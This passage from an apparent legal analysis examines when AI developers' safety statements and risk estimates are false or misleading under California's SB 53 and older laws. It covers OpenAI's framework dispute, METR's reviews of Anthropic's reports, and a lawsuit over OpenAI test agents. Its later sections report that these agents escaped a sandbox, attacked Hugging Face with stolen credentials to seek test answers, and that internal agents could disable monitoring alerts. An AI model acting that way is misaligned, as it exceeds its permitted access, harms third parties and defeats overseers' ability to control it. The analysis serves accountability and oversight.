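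The Facebook ruling is the closer parallel for AI, because a model can escape control without causing a catastrophe. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and then into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If OpenAI later wrote only that a model "could" escape a test environment, it would be describing a past event as a possibility. It could not defend that statement by pointing out that nobody had died, though it could still describe mass deaths from AI as hypothetical.

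Developers also tend to reuse text from one system card to the next, which exposes them to the same legal risk that Alphabet faced. A paragraph that describes a danger as possible may be accurate in May but misleading in August if the danger has occurred by then.

### Puffery

Courts call an assurance puffery when it is so vague that they assume nobody relies on it. Examples include "Safety is at our core" and "We build for safety at every step". The second appears in both OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Nobody could prove either sentence false, because neither specifies what the company does or how much safety is enough. The Ninth Circuit dismissed parts of the Alphabet suit on this ground because they relied on general commitments about matters such as privacy.

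The more specific an assurance is, the easier it is to test. For example, records could disprove the claim that "outside experts attack every model before release." The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI did say that, "constant oversight" would be hard to defend as puffery, because logs can show whether anyone was watching.

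Whether a statement is misleading also depends on its setting. If a reporter asks whether the fictional developer skipped a required test and its chief executive answers "safety is at our core", many listeners will take this as a denial. A court could treat that answer as misleading, although the same words would be harmless on a recruitment page.

The puffery rule suits investors, who are used to sales talk, better than it suits the general public. An ordinary reader may well find "safety is at our core" more reassuring than a table of test results, yet the law is less likely to punish a company for the slogan than for false results. Courts could be stricter under SB 53 because it protects a wider audience, but they would then have to decide how safe a company must be before it can call itself safe.

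### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within a week of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, whose wording it called ambiguous, and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

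The disputed passage is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. For each level, it describes the danger and lists the safeguards the company needs. At the High level for cybersecurity, the list includes safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the accompanying description of the danger, however, OpenAI includes a condition, explaining that a model that could get around its technical controls would threaten its other safety work "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

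OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, but said that it had not shown long-range autonomy and so did not need the misalignment safeguards. The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to require them.

OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the document. The framework tells staff to work out how each danger could arise and then choose safeguards that address it. If a danger arises only in models with long-range autonomy, safeguards against it have little use in a model without that autonomy. The list also has the heading "guidelines".

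The wording still favors the Midas Project. Each of the disputed safeguards begins with the word "Require". The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments the company can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. That suggests OpenAI should have made the argument in a formal safeguards case and could not use it to skip the case.

Outside readers mostly agreed with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's own account, reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. These critics all knew about the dispute when they read the passage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is better evidence because it was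 published in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. This commentary also says that a High rating in cybersecurity triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but it adds the word "probably", which slightly supports OpenAI's claim that the text was ambiguous.

### What a court would have to decide

A court would first need to determine which document bound OpenAI. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI did not publish the document it identifies as that framework, its Frontier Governance Framework, until May 28, 2026. Nolan's February article treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, while the July one called it voluntary. If it was voluntary in February, OpenAI would have to point to another document, since the act had required a framework since January. This question matters less for the ban on false statements,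 because a company that lies about following even a voluntary policy can be lying about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The ban also covers only statements, so skipping a safeguard does not in itself violate it. The sentence most open to legal challenge is in the system card's introduction, where OpenAI writes that it is treating the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". If those include the misalignment safeguards, the sentence is inaccurate. Much later, in a passage Gallagher found on page 29, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of internal use works only after the fact and would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". The card also explains how OpenAI reads the framework. Courts generally read a document as a whole, which helps OpenAI, but a correction that few readers reach may not make up for a prominent error.

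If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would then have to examine the claim about autonomy. The card says that OpenAI does "not yet have evidence" that the model has the long-range autonomy in question. It also admits that the company has no robust test for this and relies on substitutes. The evidence in the card is mixed:

- After simulated attacks on computer networks, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
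- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours.
- The model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular.

OpenAI's claim therefore had some basis, and the company helped readers judge how far to trust that claim by admitting that its tests were weak. The Midas Project objected that a company that can't measure autonomy can't prove its absence. This is a strong argument that OpenAI should have applied the safeguards, but a weaker one that the card was misleading, because the card disclosed the tests' weakness.

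OpenAI's explanation of what it had meant may be its greatest legal risk. The card says that the company's "intended meaning" was always that the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. This is a claim about what people at OpenAI thought in April 2025, and their drafts and messages could confirm or disprove it. No public evidence shows that the drafters wanted the safeguards for every High model, but if internal records showed that they did, the explanation would be false and OpenAI could hardly claim good faith.

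Finally, the court would have to find the statement material. An investor might not care whether OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of a coding model in real time or afterwards, but a state official probably would, because outsiders can't see internal use.

### What happened after February

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the public does not know whether the allegation led to one.

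The Hugging Face attack in July revived the dispute. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after a review. The attack strengthens the case that OpenAI needed those safeguards by the summer, but it is only weak evidence that the February card was false, because that card covered GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model than those involved in the attack.

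*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations in September. The Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into risk tiers for several dangers, including hacking and loss of control, but OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company again said it was confident in its compliance.

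The missing tiers matter more for some dangers than for others. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and the 2025 definition of that level is almost identical to the new framework's top tier for hacking. A reader could therefore infer the missing tier, so its absence hardly changes the total mix of information. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no rating for loss of control, so a reader can't infer that tier. But the complaint is mainly about omission, so it fits the duties to publish assessments and follow the framework better than it fits the ban on misleading statements.

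The Attorney General's November suit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face attack, and its title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's nuisance statute.

### Whether vague frameworks protect their authors

Vague wording makes it harder to prove that a company broke its framework. Johnston conceded this about the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and he was unsure whether the flaws in the Hugging Face attack qualified. The new framework gives OpenAI even more leeway, because the company writes that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of its loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory". The Attorney General would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise with such conditions.

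A broken promise is easier to detect when the promise is specific. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent, Gallagher reports. The company said the rule did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could see the conflict. A developer that studied these two cases would have reason to leave numbers out of its next framework.

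Companies can also keep their detailed promises out of the legally required document. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and says its risk tiers have no binding safeguards attached. Anthropic says the voluntary policy can reflect what it considers best practice, even beyond what the law requires. That is a reasonable purpose, since a company may promise less if it can be penalized for breaking any promise. Anthropic still isn't permitted to lie about following the voluntary policy.

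Ambiguity in a rule gives less protection against a charge of lying than against a charge of breaking the rule. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the government's suppliers argued that they could not have knowingly overcharged it, because the pricing rule had more than one reasonable reading. The Supreme Court held that the issue turned on how the companies themselves had understood the rule. SB 53 is a different law, but its good-faith exception raises the same question. A developer that believed its framework required a safeguard could not rely on a convenient reading that its lawyers found later.

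If other methods fail to settle what a contract means, California courts also interpret it against the party that caused the uncertainty. A framework is not a contract, and a judge may hesitate to penalize a developer for breaking an unclear rule, because people deserve fair warning of what the law forbids. But that concern is weaker when the developer wrote the rule itself. As the Midas Project argued, OpenAI could have clarified the disputed passage before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 would have required OpenAI only to publish and explain the change.

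## When a risk estimate can be false, and what good faith excuses

If a developer puts the risk of a catastrophe at 2 percent, the outcome won't show whether the estimate was right. The estimate may have been far too low even if no catastrophe happens, and a catastrophe would not prove it wrong, since an event with a 2 percent chance occurs one time in fifty. A single outcome can refute only an estimate of zero or 100 percent, so a court needs other evidence to decide whether an estimate was false or misleading.

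### Why catastrophes leave no track record

A long series of estimates is easier to check than a single one. If a weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. A forecaster whose estimates match the frequency of events is well calibrated. If it rains on only 40 of the days, the forecasts were too high as a group, even though nobody can show that the forecast for any particular day was wrong.

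Suppose the fictional developer published a risk estimate of 2 percent for each of 100 similar models, though its own best estimate was 8 percent. If 2 percent were right and the models' risks were independent, two of the models would cause a catastrophe on average, and the chance of eight or more doing so would be about one in a thousand. Eight catastrophes would therefore be very strong evidence that the published figure was too low.

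The developer has only one such model, and one outcome provides much less evidence. Suppose an outsider initially thinks that 2 percent and 8 percent are equally likely to be the right figure. If the model causes no catastrophe, the outsider's confidence in the 2 percent figure should rise only from 50 to 52 percent, because that outcome was likely under either figure. If the model does cause one, that confidence should fall to 20 percent. The outsider would have to see 47 such models in a row cause no catastrophe before becoming 95 percent confident in the 2 percent figure.

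No developer will ever have such a series. Each model differs from the last, companies change their safeguards after serious incidents, and no government would let a company continue through repeated catastrophes. Many published estimates also contain no number to score. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, uses phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that when a model does well on an alignment test, outsiders can hardly tell whether its training just taught it to game the test.

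A developer could build a partial track record by forecasting smaller and more frequent events, such as how long outside testers will need to break a new filter. Forecasts that were too optimistic year after year would be good evidence of bias. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence that the developer was right about catastrophes, because it might predict filter failures well and still misjudge the risk of a pandemic.

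### How an opinion can be false or misleading

The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. In the registration statement it filed to sell stock, it said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the stock sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which can make a company liable for a false or misleading registration statement even if the mistake was innocent.

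The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker does not hold it, if it includes a false statement of fact, or if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume.

The first concerns sincerity. Anyone who says "we believe the risk is 2 percent" is describing their own belief, so the statement is false if they believe the risk is 8 percent. But the Court said in a footnote that an insincere opinion that happens to be correct does not create liability under section 11. In *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017), the Ninth Circuit applied the same idea to Rule 10b-5, so investors who call an opinion insincere must show both that the speaker did not believe it and that it was objectively untrue.

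It is unclear what would make a probability objectively untrue when competent assessors could defend anything from 2 to 15 percent. A company that shaded its estimate down to 2 percent could argue that nobody can prove the figure wrong. But the Court made its qualification for speakers who tried to lie and accidentally told the truth, because such a lie is unlikely to harm anyone. Nobody can show that the 2 percent was accidentally right either, and the public has lost the honest judgment it needed from the people who know the model best. No court has decided the point, but the argument for liability is stronger under SB 53 than under securities law, because SB 53 protects the public's access to accurate information and does not require anyone to have lost money.

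An opinion can also be false because it includes an untrue factual claim. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote for the Court, imagined a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the best picture because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If competitors have the technology too, her sentence contains a false statement, even if she is sincere. A developer runs the same risk when it writes that it considers its model safe "because outside experts attacked every safeguard", and records can show whether they did.

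Finally, an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will assume it has looked into the question. The statement could mislead them if the company had not consulted a lawyer, had ignored its lawyers' advice, or knew the federal government took the opposite view. But readers don't expect every known fact to support an opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company could leave out those doubts, even if they later proved right.

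The fictional developer could therefore publish its estimate of 8 percent without mentioning the colleague who said 15. Its position would be much harder to defend if it published 2 percent without mentioning that the other four assessors gave higher figures, because most readers would assume that a company's published estimate reflects the general view of its experts.

The Court also said that readers consider an opinion in light of its hedges and the industry's customs, and expect more care in a registration statement than in a casual remark. By that reasoning, a court would hold a system card to a higher standard than an interview. *Omnicare* interprets a federal securities statute, so it does not bind a California court in an SB 53 case, but the court may well follow it because much of *Omnicare*'s reasoning depends on how people ordinarily understand opinions.

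### Forecasts and disputed science

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995. Under the safe harbor for forward-looking statements, a company can defeat a private securities suit if it labelled the statement as a forecast and included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also wins if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

This protection would do little for a developer accused of misstating catastrophic risk. It does not apply to cases brought by government agencies or to suits under state AI laws. It covers topics such as projected revenue, business plans and future economic performance, and the chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic does not clearly fit any of them. Congress also excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, which include the forecasts in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).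 Anthropic could still rely on an older judge-made doctrine, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading.

A developer might instead argue that its estimate is a scientific opinion, which courts should leave scientists to judge. The best authority for this is *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states. ONY and Cornerstone sold competing drugs that help premature babies breathe. Cornerstone promoted a journal article which concluded that babies given Cornerstone's drug were less likely to die than those given ONY's. ONY sued for false advertising, alleging that the article left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital.

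The Second Circuit rejected the claim, holding that a conclusion about a contested scientific question is not false advertising if the authors draw it from genuine data and accurately describe the data and their methods. Other scientists can then examine the work and publish a reply, which the court thought was a better way to settle the question than a trial.

A developer that keeps its evidence private can't easily use this argument, even though catastrophic AI risk is contested, because nobody can reply to data they haven't seen. Even invited evaluators may be unable to share what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The argument is even weaker for marketing. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), another federal appeals court upheld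 a verdict against a company that had made contested scientific claims in advertisements to customers. A developer that publishes its test results and methods along with its estimate therefore has the best claim to protection under *ONY*.

### Honest and reasonable

If a court finds a statement materially false or misleading, the good-faith exception can still protect the developer from liability. The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, which differs from the two usual standards of fault, scienter and negligence. Scienter, which Rule 10b-5 requires, means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The table compares the results for a statement already found materially false or misleading.

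| The developer's position | Rule requiring scienter | Rule requiring negligence | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the statement and checked it carefully | Not liable | Not liable | Exempt |
| Believed the statement but did not check it carefully | Not liable unless reckless | Liable | Not exempt |
| Did not believe the statement, though a careful assessor could have | Liable | Probably not liable | Not exempt |
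| Did not believe the statement, and no careful assessor could have | Liable | Liable | Not exempt |

The third row describes shading, in which a company publishes 2 percent while believing 8 percent. The company passes the test of reasonableness because a competent assessor holds the 2 percent view, but it appears to fail the test of good faith. In *People v. Nunn* (1956), the California Supreme Court described good faith as "honesty of purpose" and freedom from any intention to defraud. The company could reply that it did not mean to deceive anyone and published a figure that one of its experts would defend. That reply would be more convincing if the company had disclosed that the figure was the lowest of five.

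However, a developer does not break the law merely by failing to qualify for the exception. The Attorney General must first show that the statement was materially false or misleading, which is the hardest step in challenging a shaded estimate. The effect of SB 53 on shading depends mainly on how courts interpret "misleading". If a court decided that no estimate inside the reasonable range can be misleading, it would never consider whether the company was honest. If it decided instead that publishing an estimate implies that the company believes it, most shading would be misleading and the exception would not excuse it.

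SB 53 does not specify who must prove that the good-faith exception applies. Under California's Evidence Code, each side generally has to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defense, and California courts usually require a party that relies on an exception to a statute to prove that the exception applies. SB 53 also sets out the exception in a separate paragraph from the ban, which suggests that it is a defense for the developer to prove. The developer could object that the state should have to prove fault because it is seeking a penalty. A court will probably put the burden on the developer, but none has ruled on it yet.

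Suppose the fictional developer had kept the five assessors' answers but no record of how it arrived at 8 percent, and had published 2 percent. If it had to prove good faith, someone would have to testify that the company believed the lowest answer, and explain why. If the Attorney General had to prove bad faith, the missing record would help the company. SB 53 requires large developers to keep the unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but not records of the discussions that led to them.

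### Whose belief counts

A company can hold beliefs only through its people, so a court must decide whose beliefs to treat as the company's. Suppose the head of safety at the fictional developer puts the risk at 8 percent, the writer of the system card believes it is 2 percent because a manager told him so, and the chief executive approves the card without reading that page. The writer is sincere, but if only his belief counted, a company could protect itself by not telling its writers what its safety staff believe.

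Federal courts have disagreed in securities cases about whose knowledge counts when a company makes a false statement. Some look mainly at the people who made or approved the statement, while others also consider those who supplied the information in it. In *Glazer Capital v. Magistri* (2008), the Ninth Circuit would not let investors rely on a general claim that the company must have known. But it said such a claim might be enough if a statement were so important and so dramatically false that some officials must have known it was false.

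SB 53 uses a good-faith standard rather than a fraud standard, so a California court could take a broader view. One sensible approach is to consider the beliefs of whoever was responsible for the estimate and anyone who changed it before publication. In the example, the company's belief would then be 8 percent.

Even this approach fails if nobody combines the five assessors' answers into a single estimate. The company then has no best estimate to contradict, so it can publish any of the five with less risk of being accused of insincerity. A developer that wanted this freedom would have a reason not to ask its experts for a joint estimate. The reasonableness requirement partly addresses this problem, because a court could find it unreasonable to publish one assessor's answer as the company's view without considering the other four.

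### Five sentences from the fictional developer

**"There is no risk"** is the easiest sentence to condemn, because it is phrased as a fact, all five assessors contradict it, and no competent assessor could defend a figure of zero. One chance in twelve is not negligible when many people could die, so it would not help the company to say that it meant only that the risk was negligible. The exception would not apply even to an executive who sincerely believed the sentence, because the belief would be unreasonable.

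**"Our best estimate is 2 percent."** This statement is false because the company's best estimate is 8 percent, even though 2 percent is inside the reasonable range. It misreports the result of the company's own assessment. The Attorney General can use internal records to prove what the company concluded, without proving the true level of risk, so the qualification in *Omnicare* should matter less here.

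**"The risk is very low."** People understand such phrases in very different ways. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent. A court would check the rest of the system card for the phrase's meaning. If the card defined "very low" as below 1 percent, the sentence would be outside the reasonable range and contrary to the company's own belief. A comparison with other dangers might also explain the phrase. If the card gave no guidance, the company could say that it regarded 8 percent as very low, and the Attorney General would have to show that reasonable readers took the phrase to mean much less. Internal messages in which staff called the same risk "worrying" would be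 useful evidence.

**"The risk is low, based on extensive testing."** The second half of this sentence adds a factual claim that the Attorney General can check. If the developer ran only a few tests, its opinion contains a false statement of fact. If it ran thousands but none covered the model's most dangerous uses, the claim of extensive testing is true but still misleads readers about the basis for the opinion. Readers would also assume that the tests supported the conclusion. If the testers reported inconclusive results and managers chose "low" for other reasons, the developer has misdescribed how it reached its view. Saying "low, though our tests were limited" would, if accurate, carry less legal risk and give readers more information.

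A company that says nothing does not break the ban, whatever it believes, though a large developer would probably break its separate duty to publish. The ban therefore gives a small developer that believes the risk is 8 percent a slight incentive to stay silent, because even an honest estimate could be challenged as unreasonable.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them show how hard these questions are to answer with real evidence. The public evidence does not show that Anthropic lied in any of the statements discussed here.

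In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but said it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Its own tests of the model reassured it, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

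METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that much of Anthropic's case depended on a survey of 16 of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had few participants, coarse answer options and framing that could affect the replies. These are reasons to doubt Anthropic's argument, but they do not make its conclusion misleading, since a company that shows readers weak evidence has not hidden the weakness. A bigger problem is that Anthropic's report also relied on unpublished evidence from internal tests and from monitoring for signs of faster research, which readers had to take on trust.

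METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. Under *Omnicare*, this is a false statement of fact within an opinion, and it can be proved false without settling how large the risk is. A single answer probably would not have changed many readers' minds, so the error may well be immaterial. Nothing suggests that it was more than a slip. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version of the report.

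In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" but wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. If that was its honest view, it chose the less convenient of two defensible ratings and did not shade the estimate in its own favor.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. The reason matters because good safeguards might keep the risk low as models improve, whereas a risk that is low only because the models are weak will rise as they become stronger. A reader who accepted the rating but misunderstood the reason for it would still be reassured after the risk had risen.

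### A speed-up of almost two

In the most difficult statement in its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

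METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic had set its early warning threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the definition from the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July. A developer meets the threshold when it observes or expects its overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and it is plausible that AI is the cause. In its November review, METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed this threshold.

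"Twice as fast" can refer to several quantities. In informal polls that Brinsa describes, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers roughly tenfold to double the pace of overall progress, because experiments also need computing power and new ideas become harder to find. Staff could therefore feel 12 times faster while the company truthfully reported that overall progress was less than twice as fast. A company that didn't say which quantity it meant could mislead readers even if its number was correct.

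In early November, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that it already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus again and said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

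Anthropic has a good case that it was honest, because the speed-up is very difficult to measure. Most of METR's team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main calculation from test scores gave 1.9, and other assumptions that mostly fitted the data about as well gave between 1.1 and 2.9. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's models scored too high on its best task-based tests for those tests to measure further progress.

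Other informed people had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The August report also covered models up to July 15, so METR's estimate for October does not show that progress had already doubled by that July cutoff.

Anthropic also gave METR the private report and let it publish its criticism, which a company trying to hide the acceleration would have had little reason to do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies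 go faster. METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Internal records could distinguish honest error from shading and falsehood, first by showing what the people responsible for the August report believed when they finished it. If they had carefully calculated a best estimate just below two, the public sentence accurately reported their view, and it would remain honest even if later evidence showed that the true figure had been higher. If they privately thought that two or more was most likely but chose a lower figure because they could defend it, they shaded the estimate. If they had already concluded that AI had at least doubled the speed and wrote that it had not, the statement was false.

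An investigator would also want to know why the public version left out the remark that the speed-up might exceed two. The authors may have cut it to save space, or to avoid revealing something useful to competitors. If an editor cut it because it made the threshold look close, the remaining sentence could be a half-truth even though the central estimate was sincere. Drafts and comments on them would probably show the reason.

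Dated forecasts are the important records for judging when Anthropic met the threshold. The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could have met the threshold in August while its research was still less than twice as fast. If its forecasts at that time already predicted a doubling, it would have to explain why it waited until November. "May imminently meet" was a fair description if Anthropic made its final decision after filing the earlier amendment, but if it had already decided, it was presenting something that had happened as only a possibility. Investors may also welcome news of faster progress, so an investigator should check whether the forecasts supported the November statement too. Outsiders don't have these records and would need a subpoena or an employee willing to talk to get them.

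## Lawsuits over AI companies' safety statements

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI for misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. The state relied on statutes that predate the AI laws and apply to all businesses. Florida and several advocacy groups have also sued AI developers, and Anthropic's stock offering gave investors rights against that company. These older laws let more people sue than SB 53 does and offer remedies it lacks, but they mainly protect customers and investors.

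### The attack on Hugging Face

The California case centers on an attack by OpenAI's software. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. The tests took place in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the models off the internet. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during such experiments.

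According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions against it over two and a half days. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI said its AI got into the servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

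Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. It said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after the attack occurred.

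### The assurances that California calls misleading

According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to contain them. The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances, and much will therefore depend on OpenAI's exact words.

The state's best evidence about monitoring is OpenAI's own account. A company constantly watching its experiments should have noticed hundreds of agents attacking another business before the victim did. The state also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI may have known that its assurances were wrong if staff ignored the signs, but it may have believed them if staff missed the signs. Even then, it had little basis for calling its monitoring robust.

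OpenAI can partly answer by pointing to its February system card, where it admitted that its internal monitoring worked only after the fact. But that admission concerned internal use of a finished model, not experiments with unfinished ones.

The escape proves that the sandbox was too weak, but not that OpenAI knew this when it vouched for its sandboxes. The state says the company kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. Earlier test results and incident logs could show whether that is true. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire. That would be easier to prove, because the state can compare the framework with the system OpenAI built.

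The state also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list while knowing of the others, it told a half-truth. The gap is much weaker evidence of deception if the company offered them as examples or had not yet found the rest. The two counts may also use different definitions of loss of control.

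OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said most of the cases were low in severity and had little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and the BBC. Their low severity may explain why OpenAI did not publish them all, but even a harmless escape is evidence about whether the company could contain a stronger model.

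Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to Boone, the company disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These findings help the state show that the models are dangerous, but they are weak evidence of deception because OpenAI published them itself.

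OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic, Meta and Google have also said that their models carried out similar attacks. Those incidents may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than the industry norm. They do not answer the charge of deception, because other companies' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring were true.

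The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. The Attorney General announced the investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. If the state is right, it had to sue without most of the internal records that would show what the company believed.

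### Why California used older laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, and the state seeks its penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

That law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A statement is "fraudulent" under it if it is likely to deceive reasonable members of the audience. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the company knew the statement was misleading, that anyone relied on it or that anyone lost money. The law also has no counterpart to SB 53's good-faith exception. It therefore suits a state that has seen few of OpenAI's internal records.

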